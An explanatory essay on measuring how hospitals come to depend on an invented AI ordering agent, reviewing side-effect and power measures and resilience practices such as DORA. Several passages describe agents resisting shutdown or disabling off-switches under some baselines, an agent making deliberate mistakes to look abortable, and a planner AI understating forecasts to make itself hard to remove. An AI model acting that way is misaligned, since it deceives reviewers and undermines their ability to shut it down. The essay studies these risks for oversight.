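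A simplified version of the hospital example is enough to test these measures. An agent orders one hospital's medicines, and on any day it can either place the orders or stop. At first, the hospital's buyers could take over the same morning. Once they have left, returning to manual ordering would take 26 weeks. As before, the hospital scores 100 if it never adopted the agent, 130 while the agent is running, and 70 if the agent stops after the buyers have left. A measure that registers dependence should change when the buyers leave, even though the agent's work stays the same.

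### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number of points. The agent's power in state $s$ is

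$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under goal $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over goals drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later count $\gamma$ times as much. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

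Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With $n$ such states, the power is $n/(n+1)$.

The ordering agent has two states to choose from, ordering and stopped, so its power is 2/3. After the buyers leave, it has the same two states, so its power is still 2/3. The stopped state is now much worse for the hospital, but the formula doesn't include the hospital's position.

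The agent's measured power rises if the model includes how the hospital responds to the prospect of losing the agent. Suppose that, once the buyers have gone, the hospital would grant the agent administrator rights rather than let it stop. The agent can then choose a third state, ordering with administrator rights, and its power rises to 3/4. Adding only the harm that follows a stoppage would not raise its power, because the harm gives the agent no new options.

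Suppose the hospital decides once, before the agent's next move, whether to switch it off for good. The chance of a shutdown is 1/2 while the buyers are there and 1/10 after they leave. The agent's power is 1/2 if it is off and 2/3 if it is left on, so its average power, weighted by these chances, rises from 0.58 to 0.65 when the buyers leave. The increase comes entirely from the hospital's reluctance to switch the agent off, so the agent does not have to threaten anyone. Users' protests similarly kept GPT-4o available for another six months.

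Even when the model includes people's responses, the power measure is a poor guide to how dependent the hospital is. The agent's power is 3/4 whether the hospital would lose 60 points or 6, as long as it gives in. And if the modeller splits the stopped state into ten slightly different ones, the agent's power rises from 2/3 to 11/12, although nothing at the hospital has changed.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

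Turner and colleagues use the definition to prove theorems about which actions are best for most goals. If the futures open to an agent from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the state with more futures gives at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" is defined by taking any assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many versions favour each side. An agent that has been shut down has only one future, so for most goals the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

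Thorstad, who distinguished between power being useful and an agent seeking it, examines these results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He does not dispute the proofs but argues that they give little support to the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve one's own goals, so an agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome can seek power by shutting itself down. Designers also do not choose rewards by shuffling them, so what holds for most permutations of a reward may not hold for the one they choose. For example, most permutations of a decent person's values would count against helping an old lady, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her.

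He also describes a "Dreamland Problem", in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. Inside the network, the agent can count sheep in many ways but can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If the agent would go in, designers have an easy remedy for agents that avoid shutdown. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would instead regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then counting states does not predict what it will do.

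The same objection is also a reason not to read much into the jump from 2/3 to 11/12. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with what agents will try to do, and the hospital's buyers leave regardless of what the agent is trying to do. His criticism weakens the case for expecting the agent to exploit the hospital's dependence, but gives no reason to think the hospital depends on the agent less.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

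A designer might ask an agent to fetch something and forget to mention the vase in its way. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation to try to limit the damage from such omissions. The agent is given auxiliary goals besides its task, and loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. Breaking the vase affects every goal that involves vases, so the agent loses reward for breaking it even if nobody thought to forbid it.

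For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty and the agent's resulting reward are

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

$R$ is the reward for the assigned task, and each $R_i$ is an auxiliary goal. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. SCALE makes the penalty comparable across situations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

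Suppose the ordering agent has one auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for each day the hospital's orders go out. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point every day forever is worth 100.

| | Value if the agent orders today | Value if it does nothing today | Penalty for ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in place | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Buyers gone | 100 | 99 | 1 |

While the buyers are there, they place the orders whenever the agent doesn't. After they leave, an idle day means losing that day's orders, but the agent can resume the next morning. The penalty changes when the buyers leave, but the agent incurs it for continuing to order. Stopping has no penalty because the formula compares every other action with stopping. The agent also loses nothing under this goal by making the buyers redundant, since it can always place the orders itself.

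Adding people's responses helps a little, as it did with the power formula. Suppose the agent has a second auxiliary goal, worth 1 point for each day with administrator rights, and the hospital would again grant those rights only once its buyers had gone. Each day of good service then brings the rights one day closer, which changes the attainable value by at most 1 point, although the rights are worth 100 once the agent can get them. The daily penalties add up over the years, but each day the agent weighs only that day's small penalty against a full day's useful work, so it will usually go on working.

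The method works better on an agent that might resist shutdown, a case closer to what its designers intended. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that has been turned off. They tested this in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the episode ended within two steps unless the agent disabled the switch. An agent using the full method left the switch alone, while an agent penalised only for decreases disabled it.

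The agent also had to look several steps ahead. One step before the deadline passes, the agent loses little by doing nothing, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. A one-step comparison would therefore put the gain from disabling the switch at 1 point, but the true gain is 250 points at the tests' discount rate of 0.996.

### Penalising states that become hard to reach

Relative reachability is a penalty for making states of the world harder to get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $c$ with a baseline state $b$, which is where the world would be under some alternative. Writing $\rho(x;y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, the penalty is

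$$D(c,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\ \rho(b;y) - \rho(c;y)\big\}, \qquad \rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n$ states $y$ in the model and includes only losses. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$, which is at most 1, sets how much each step of delay counts.

For the hospital, the state of interest is the one in which staff order by hand and on time. Take a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline, so this state has a reachability of 1. With the buyers gone it is 26 weekly steps away:

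| Weekly factor $\gamma_r$ | Reachability now | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (delay does not count) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Relative reachability can therefore register the loss of the fallback before anything stops, if the measure counts delay. Otherwise it penalises only irreversible changes, and it would miss this loss because hospitals can eventually hire buyers again.

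The 26-week figure is a forecast of how people would respond if the agent withdrew. The agent cannot hire buyers, so the hospital can return to ordering by hand only if the agent steps aside, or announces that it will, and the hospital rebuilds its ability to do so. A model that left out the hospital's response would give the wrong reachability, however well it described the agent. The measure also averages over every state in the model, so losing one fallback among a million states hardly changes it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about.

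### Plans that people can call off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed that an AI's plan as a whole should be abortable. In the example in *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an AI builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink, and they keep running after the AI is switched off. An abortable plan would include an instruction that could make the nanomachines destroy themselves at any point, so that the half-finished plan and the abort together would leave the world much as it would have been without them.

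Yudkowsky gives no formula, but Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, has one that needs only a small change. It measures a policy's impact as the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. To test for abortability at time $t$, one can put the aborted plan in place of the finished one:

$$A_t = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,(o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi \text{ until } t,\ \text{then abort})\,\big\|.$$

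Here $o$ is the outcome, $\pi$ is the plan, $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing throughout, and the double bars measure distance. If the distance is the difference in the hospital's score, $A_t$ is about 0 while the buyers are in place and equals the shortfall of 30 after they leave. By then an operator can still switch the agent off in a second, but the plan is no longer abortable.

This comparison fits dependence better than the others, but it needs a general measure of distance between outcomes. Arbital lists reasons why nobody has a good one. For example, an AI that cures cancer could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. At the hospital, an agent could keep its plan abortable by making just enough mistakes that nobody dares to lay off a buyer.

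The entry credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out another difficulty, which arises when two AIs would each take over the other's task. Each can reason that almost nothing would change if it did nothing, and so count its own impact as close to zero. Two ordering agents that back each other up would each look easy to remove, although the hospital could not manage if both were removed.

### What to compare a stoppage with

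Every measure that compares outcomes needs a baseline, and for a service that people depend on, the baseline can decide whether stopping counts as harm. The simplest way to see this is to apply the comparison directly to the hospital's score once the buyers have gone:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Stop now (70) | Keep running (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never acted | 100 | 30 worse | 30 better |
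| The agent does nothing from now on | 70 | No change | 60 better |
| The agent keeps running | 130 | 60 worse | No change |

Suppose the operator now asks the agent to shut down. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted and only losses count, complying incurs a penalty of 30 and refusing incurs none. Making the hospital dependent has therefore given the agent a reason to refuse. Counting gains as well as losses removes this reason, since both choices are then 30 points from the baseline. But the measure then penalizes a benefit to the hospital as much as an equal harm.

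The off-switch tests show the same pattern. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with this baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility measures penalised only decreases, but not when they penalised any difference. They warn that penalising any difference can also keep an agent from making changes people want. Nobody in those tests depended on the agent staying on.

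Attainable utility preservation usually compares an agent's action with doing nothing from now on, a baseline called stepwise inaction. This baseline never gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but it also gives no reason to warn the hospital or hand over the work first, because stopping abruptly counts as no change. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on a winding road. The car crashes if the driver does nothing, so a driver compared with that baseline is never penalised for spilling the coffee. The hospital is in a similar position after three years of reliance.

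This baseline works somewhat better if it compares what would happen if the agent worked today and then stopped with what would happen if it stopped now. If the hospital's score without the agent falls from 100 to 70 over 600 working days, each day's work lowers it by 0.05 on average. The penalty comes while the agent could still act differently, but it is again tiny compared with the benefit of the day's work.

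The researchers had good reasons for moving away from the baseline in which the agent never acted. In one gridworld, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Undoing its effects could be what a hospital wants from an AI system, if that means training new buyers before leaving. If the baseline is the starting state instead, the agent tries to prevent changes it didn't cause. In another gridworld, it took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry person could eat it.

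The default can be something other than inaction. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to complete possible later tasks, and use a baseline policy to leave out tasks that would not have been achievable by default. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the outcomes of actions are certain. For the hospital, the default could be a 26-week handover, so an abrupt stop would count as harm and an orderly one as normal. But the agent would then also count an emergency shutdown as harm, which is a problem if someone discovers a dangerous fault and needs to turn it off immediately.

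### Measures of people's power

The hospital's dependence is easier to see if the measure describes the hospital. A simple version takes the idea behind Turner's definition and applies it to people. Let $G$ be a list of goals the hospital might have, and let $V_g(s)$ be 1 if the hospital could achieve goal $g$ from state $s$, given how the agent and its operator would respond, and 0 otherwise. The hospital's power is then

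$$H(s) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} V_g(s).$$

| Could the hospital... | Never adopted | Running, buyers in place | Running, buyers gone | Stopped, buyers gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supply its wards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| accept orders until six in the evening? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| supply its wards with the agent off for a month? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| refuse the operator's demands and still supply its wards? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
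| $H$ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The hospital's power halves when the buyers leave, while its score stays at 130. None of the agent-side measures gave such a clear signal. However, the result depends on which goals are listed. With only the first two, the hospital would seem to have lost nothing, and a reviewer who thought to add the other two was probably already worried about dependence.

A measure called empowerment avoids listing goals. It is the largest amount of information that a party's actions can carry about what happens next:

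$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

$A$ is the party's action, $S'$ is the resulting state, $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the party can bring about. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a proposal to reward an AI according to an estimate of a person's empowerment, which might help the AI avoid some side effects that harm that person.

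Empowerment can miss the loss of a fallback. A hospital with buyers can tell them to order or not to order, and a hospital with only the agent can leave it on or switch it off. Both hospitals have two possible outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit in each case. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection more generally. Empowerment does not change when one reachable state replaces another, so an agent could replace the sushi with a vase without a penalty.

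Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham go further in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), proposing to make human power the AI's objective. Their measure covers a wide variety of possible goals, allows for people's limited rationality, and gives extra weight to those with little power. Because the measure is long-term, an agent that pursued it from the start would have reason to keep the buyers in practice if its model predicted that they would leave.

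If the buyers have already gone, though, the baseline problem returns. Stopping would reduce the hospital's power in the table from 1/2 to 0, so an agent that maximised $H$ would have a reason to refuse to stop. Adding "switch the agent off whenever we choose" to the list of goals would count against refusing, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give that goal relative to supplying the wards.

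Most of the evidence for these measures comes from toy environments. The original tests of attainable utility preservation, relative reachability and the future-task method all used gridworlds. Exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. Heitzig and Potham illustrate their objective in small, stylised situations.

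Attainable utility preservation has been developed furthest. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied it to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the method by replacing the attainable values with any scoring function and adjusting the weight of the penalty during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. In principle, the score could be how well a hospital would manage without its agent. Someone would still have to estimate that score, and the Game of Life tests don't model staff leaving because an agent does their work well.

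## How a reviewer can estimate the dependencies a plan will create

Before approving the ordering agent, a plan reviewer would have to estimate how well the hospitals could manage without it in its third year. Businesses make similar estimates for systems they already use, and a reviewer can adapt their methods to a system that nobody has used yet.

Most of the steps come from three existing practices. In a business impact analysis, an organisation works out what it would lose if something it relies on stopped working. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess how replaceable they are and plan how to leave them. Britain's rules for financial firms add a stated limit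 on disruption.

| Step | Existing practice |
|---|---|
| List every party whose work will use the plan's outputs, including parties the plan does not name | SBOMs and DORA's registers |
| Record each party's fallback and how fast it will decay | Business impact analysis |
| Estimate the loss from sudden removal at several dates | Business impact analysis |
| Estimate the exit time | DORA's exit plans |
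| Look for suppliers that several parties share | DORA's concentration assessment |
| Compare the results with a stated limit | British rules on "impact tolerance" |

### Listing who will rely on the plan

The current guidance on SBOMs is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with partners in 13 other countries. Under this guidance, an SBOM should list every component of a program, at every level of nesting. Where information is missing, whoever writes the list should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

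A reviewer can ask the planner to write "none", "unknown" or "withheld" rather than leave part of a plan blank. If a plan leaves the users of the agent's forecasts blank, there may be no users, the planner may not know who they are, or it may know and prefer not to tell. An entry of "unknown" or "withheld" at least shows the reviewer where to investigate.

However, an SBOM lists what a system depends on, while the reviewer needs to know who depends on the system. An SBOM for the ordering agent would list its language model and forecasting software, but not the wards, finance staff and medicine suppliers that use its output. A DORA register likewise lists the companies a bank buys from, but not the people who rely on the bank.

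Supervisors can combine many firms' registers to see which firms would suffer if a shared supplier failed, such as a cloud company that hundreds of banks list. Kocatepe (2025), in *Supervisory focus*, describes how the German financial regulator BaFin and its European counterparts use the registers to find suppliers that much of the industry relies on. EU supervisors drew on the registers to choose the 19 suppliers they named as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

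Nobody has started using the system in a new plan, so the reviewer has no registers to combine and has to start by asking who could use each output. The agent's orders go to suppliers. Its forecasts would also interest anyone who plans production, deliveries or cash, and its speed would matter to wards that want a later ordering deadline.

Firms have struggled to fill in existing lists correctly, even though they know whom they pay. Almost 1,000 firms took part in a 2024 trial of the DORA registers, and only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data-quality check, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Half of the rest failed fewer than 5 of the 116 checks. For 2026, supervisors planned a further round of checks on the content. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives a dummy company code and a supplier called "not applicable" as examples of entries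 that would fail.

Such checks can catch a nonsensical entry but not a supplier that a firm forgot to list. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* describes the same weakness in SBOMs. CISA's minimum requirements don't include a test of completeness, though CISA mentions tools that can examine a finished program for unlisted components. A reviewer has no comparable tool for finding a plan's future users. The nearest substitute is probably to call a few suppliers and ask what they would do with a free demand forecast.

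An online AI service also changes more often than software that a customer installs. CISA recommends a new software bill of materials (SBOM) for every version, but warns that cloud software changes so often that exchanging these lists could overwhelm both vendors and customers. The list of people who use an AI system's output will also go out of date, and the vendor may not know when it does.

### Estimating what each party would lose

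*Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, starts with what an organisation has to accomplish and works back to what it needs to do so. Whatever supports an essential function is as important as the function itself. The guide focuses on technology, but its broader definition of an asset includes staff and institutional knowledge. By that reasoning, the pharmacies' remaining buyers are as important as supplying the wards, even if the finance department sees them only as a cost.

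The guide recommends assuming that the loss comes at the worst time, such as an online shop's busiest day of the year. It also recommends considering partial failures. If an ordering agent stopped completely, everyone would switch to the fallback within hours. If it kept running but missed one line in twenty, the pharmacies would lose 600 lines a week and might take some time to notice.

A business impact analysis leaves the probability of a loss for a later stage. This suits a reviewer concerned with influence, because an operator can win concessions by threatening to remove a system, even if it never does. The reviewer would still need to know how likely accidental outages are to decide how much to spend preparing for them.

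Quinn and colleagues consider consistency more important than precision in these analyses. A reviewer who applies the same rough method to two competing plans may correctly see which would be harder to undo, even if both totals are wrong.

ISO also has an international specification for business impact analysis, which it confirmed as current in 2025 (ISO, 2021). The specification doesn't prescribe a single process. According to iTeh Standards' *Security and resilience*, an organisation that follows it estimates the longest disruption it could tolerate and sets a target time for resuming each activity. It then repeats the analysis periodically, for example once a year, or when something significant changes.

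A reviewer who followed this guidance on the day of approval would conclude that the hospitals could lose the agent without harm, since they still had 30 buyers. That would be correct for that day, but not necessarily for the third year. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the analysis for several later dates, forecasting how much of each fallback will remain.

A reviewer can forecast the decay by asking who would use the fallback in an ordinary week. The pharmacies' spreadsheet went out of date within half a year because nobody needed it while the agent was working. The buyers' skills would last somewhat longer because a few unusual orders would still give them practice. If nobody would use a fallback in ordinary work and no budget pays for its upkeep, the reviewer should assume it will be gone by the second date.

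### Exit plans and shared suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a financial firm to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives and write plans for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. It must also test these plans and make sure it could leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients.

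European banks seem to have been far from that position before the rules applied. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) used data from the end of 2023 on critical functions that banks had outsourced to external providers. For 82 percent of these functions, the provider would be difficult or impossible to replace. Of that 82 percent, 95 percent would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So for about 78 percent of the functions, banks could not easily do either.

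These figures come from data the banks submitted themselves. A bank that has never moved a function can only guess how difficult it would be, and the figures combine "difficult" with "impossible", which would mean very different exit times. A reviewer should therefore ask how many weeks an exit would take and which task would take the longest. For the ordering agent, that task might be the safety certification of a replacement, and adding programmers could do little to speed it up.

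Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm covered by DORA must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several contracts with that supplier or with closely connected suppliers. If the supplier can subcontract the work, the firm must weigh the risks of subcontracting too. This can be laborious, since the ECB found that contracts had an average of four subcontractors. It also found that half of banks' spending on critical external services went to only 30 providers.

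Kocatepe notes that not every concentration is a risk. Supervisors look most closely at suppliers that many firms use and that would be very difficult to replace. They also watch for geographical concentration, because sanctions or a trade dispute could affect several suppliers in the same country at once. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list of 19 critical suppliers includes data-centre and network companies as well as large cloud providers.

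The check that each firm makes before signing doesn't show whether other firms rely on the same suppliers. A bank with two unconnected suppliers can pass it even if every other bank relies on the same two. Supervisors can see the shared reliance from the combined registers, but only after the banks have signed. A reviewer considering one plan for 12 hospitals can look for suppliers they would all share before anyone signs, by drawing the network and searching it for cut vertices (nodes whose removal would disconnect it). The drawing would still leave out hospitals in other regions that use the same agent.

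Early evidence on incidents under DORA gives some reason for concern about suppliers. Almost a third of major incidents began with failures at third parties, which include other financial firms and infrastructure providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). But two thirds of all major incidents caused little or no disruption to clients or transactions, which suggests that firms often detect and contain failures well. These incidents don't test firms' exit plans, because a firm can usually wait for a failed supplier to recover.

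### Stating the limit in advance

The reviewer also needs to know how large a loss would be unacceptable. *Operational resilience* (2026), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service. Further disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Firms express the limit as a length of time, along with any other relevant measure.

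The hospitals should set their limit before they see the estimates. If managers first learn that the agent will save a lot of money and that its removal would leave 50,000 orders unfilled, they may well decide that 50,000 is tolerable.

British firms had until the end of March 2025 to map what their important services rely on and test whether they could stay within their limits. A year later, the FCA reported good progress but said many firms would find it hard to stay within those limits during a severe cyber attack or a significant outage at a supplier. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA also found that firms' maps had focused largely on technology and needed to include all the third parties that firms depend on. A map of the pharmacies' technology would include the agent's cloud provider but could leave out a medicine supplier that had stopped making its own demand estimates.

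### The calculation for the hospitals

In the invented example, 12 hospitals need 12,000 order lines a week, and each human buyer can handle 400. Suppose that the hospitals have enough stock for two weeks and that certifying a substitute agent would take ten. If the original agent stopped without warning, stock would cover the first two weeks, and the buyers would have to cover the other eight as well as they could. With $b$ buyers, the number of unfilled lines is

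$$U = (12{,}000 - 400\,b) \times (10 - 2).$$

The reviewer forecasts how many buyers will remain at each date:

| | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Lines they can place per week | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Lines left over per week | 0 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| Unfilled lines over eight weeks | 0 | 48,000 | 76,800 |
| Plan's resource budget | Fixed allowance | Same | Same |

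All the unfilled lines count towards the shortfall, because the hospitals would still have 30 buyers placing every order if they had never adopted the agent. The first year accounts for more than 60 percent of the three-year total, so a reviewer who looked only at month 36 would see the size of the problem but not how early it began.

Suppose the hospitals had set a limit of 20,000 unfilled lines. The plan would stay within that limit at month 1 but exceed it at months 12 and 36. The hospitals would need at least 24 buyers to stay under the limit. If buyers leave at a steady rate during the first year, the number falls below 24 just after month 6, so with an annual review the hospitals would discover the problem almost six months late. They could catch it immediately by starting a review when the seventh buyer leaves.

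A limit expressed only in weeks would be less useful here, because the gap lasts eight weeks whether removal happens at month 12 or month 36, even though the later removal leaves 28,800 more lines unfilled.

The reviewer can then change the assumptions one at a time to see which matter most:

| Assumption | Month 12 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 48,000 | 76,800 |
| Buyers are out of practice and work at half speed | 72,000 | 86,400 |
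| Buyers rotate among products, so all stocks run down evenly | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Certification takes 20 weeks | 108,000 | 172,800 |

Lost practice adds more unfilled lines at month 12 than at month 36, because 15 buyers are still there at month 12 and their speed matters. But the exit time has the largest effect at both dates. Certification could easily take 20 weeks if other regions lost the same agent and joined the queue for the same substitute, so the reviewer needs to look for shared suppliers before settling on an exit time.

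The totals also don't separate urgent order lines from the rest. Six buyers can place a fifth of the lines, so if no more than a fifth are urgent, they could place all of those and leave items such as paper towels for later. If half were urgent, the 76,800 lines left unplaced would include a lot of medicine that patients needed soon. The reviewer should therefore ask for a separate count of urgent lines.

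### Uptake that the plan does not mention

The calculation leaves out the medicine suppliers, who decided for themselves to use the agent's forecasts. Suppose that by month 36 they have stopped making their own forecasts and, without the agent, could deliver only three quarters of what the buyers order. A quarter of the buyers' 2,400 weekly lines would then go unfilled as well, adding 4,800 lines over the eight weeks and bringing the total to 81,600. The suppliers' other customers might also receive late deliveries, including hospitals that had never used the agent.

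A plan cannot list everyone who will decide to rely on the system, because many of them have not yet heard of it. The reviewer can still look at who receives similar information today and whether the system's output would be cheaper or better. If suppliers already buy demand forecasts from a consultant, they will probably take free ones from the system.

A reviewer can avoid some of the forecasting by estimating an upper bound. With no buyers, the hospitals would have 96,000 unfilled lines. If they could tolerate that, the reviewer wouldn't have to predict how many buyers will leave. Similarly, the reviewer could assume that every supplier with access to the forecasts will stop making its own. But almost any useful plan may fail such a test, and the reviewer would then still have to estimate what people will probably do.

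### Foreseeing effects while they are easy to change

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become so much a part of society that changing it is slow and expensive.

The hospital example has the same structure. In month 1 the hospitals could drop the agent without disruption, but the reviewer can see only that 30 buyers have less to do. By month 36 anyone can see that only six buyers remain, but removing the agent would leave 76,800 lines unfilled.

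The dilemma is less severe for effects that are easier to predict. It is much easier to predict that hospitals will eventually stop paying 24 people to do work that the agent does than that a finance analyst will use the agent's forecasts to plan the hospitals' cash, which few people would have predicted. A reviewer who predicts only the staffing changes will still find most of the loss in the calculation.

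Between the two extremes, at month 4, about four buyers would have left, enough to suggest a trend, and the hospitals would still be within their limit. The reviewer can schedule a review for the first date when evidence will be available and leaving will still be easy. DORA's requirement that a firm inform its supervisor if a function becomes critical or important after the firm signs the contract could serve a similar purpose, but it depends on the firm noticing the change. Collingridge's own response was to favour decisions that remain easy to correct, which reduces the need for good foresight.

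### When the planner knows more than the reviewer

A capable planner may be better than the reviewer at predicting how the staffing director and the suppliers will respond to the agent. This would help an honest planner warn the hospitals. But a planner that wanted its agent to become hard to remove could use the same predictions to make the plan look safe.

Suppose the planner expects six buyers to remain at month 36 but writes 28 in its forecast. The estimated loss is then 6,400 lines, well under the limit of 20,000. The reviewer may have no evidence against the figure, because hospitals might keep 28 buyers if they valued a strong fallback. An overconfident planner could give the same wrong figure without intending to deceive.

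The reviewer can ask for forecasts at early dates as well as late ones. A planner that predicts 28 buyers will remain at month 36 can hardly predict fewer at month 6, and the reviewer can check the month 6 forecast before most of the buyers have left. This check gives the planner a reason to be accurate only if a bad forecast counts against it later, for example when it proposes its next plan. A planner that cares about only one plan could ignore that penalty.

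Competing planners, as in Drexler's scheme, could also help, because a planner can improve its own proposal's chances by pointing out users whom a rival left out. But if all the proposals would make the buyers redundant, no planner gains an advantage by mentioning it. Systems built on the same underlying model may also overlook the same people.

The reviewer knows some things that the planner may not. A reviewer who has worked in a hospital may know that vacant posts are usually cut in a budget round, or that one supplier always copies its largest competitor. The reviewer could also ask the buyers, who probably know which of their colleagues intend to retire soon. A planner would have less influence over these conversations than over the documents it submits.

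### How accurate the forecasts are likely to be

There is little good evidence on how accurately people forecast adoption by outsiders or the time needed to leave a system. In one case, the Pentagon's removal of Claude, an outside estimate was that certifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months, but the department stopped using Claude in roughly seven months.

If the hospitals' estimate of ten weeks were too long by the same proportion, certification would take between four and six weeks. The loss at month 36 would then be about 19,000 to 38,000 lines instead of 76,800, and at the lower end the plan would just meet the limit. An underestimate would be more dangerous, because if certification took 15 weeks, the loss would rise to 124,800 lines. The percentage error in the loss is larger than in the exit time because the two weeks of stock stay the same.

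One case cannot show which error is more common. Outsiders may underestimate how quickly a determined organisation like the Pentagon can move. Many executives in IBM's survey did not fully understand their AI dependencies, and they would probably overestimate how quickly their own organisations could move.

A reviewer should therefore give a range for the exit time and check whether the decision changes within it. If the plan exceeds the limit even with the shortest plausible exit time, a better forecast would not change the decision. When the decision depends on the estimate, a trial is more informative than another opinion. The hospitals could certify a substitute for one pharmacy and time the work, although moving 12 pharmacies at once might take longer. Tests of exit plans under DORA could also provide better evidence if supervisors published how long each test took alongside the firm's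 estimate.

Reviewers can also keep a record of their own errors. Suppose a reviewer predicted 15 buyers at month 12 and finds 12. The loss is then 57,600 lines instead of the predicted 48,000, and the forecast for month 36 probably needs to change too. After 20 or 30 plans, the reviewer would know whether they tend to underestimate how quickly staff leave. The record would be less useful for new kinds of AI agents, since people may adopt them faster than any agent in the record.

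### Reviewers who rely on AI

A plan for 12 hospitals might affect several hundred suppliers, wards and offices, so a reviewer might want an AI system to trace them all. The system could read contracts, search for shared suppliers and recalculate the losses for many dates. But if it came from the same developer as the planner, it might overlook the same things, and one outage could stop both planning and review.

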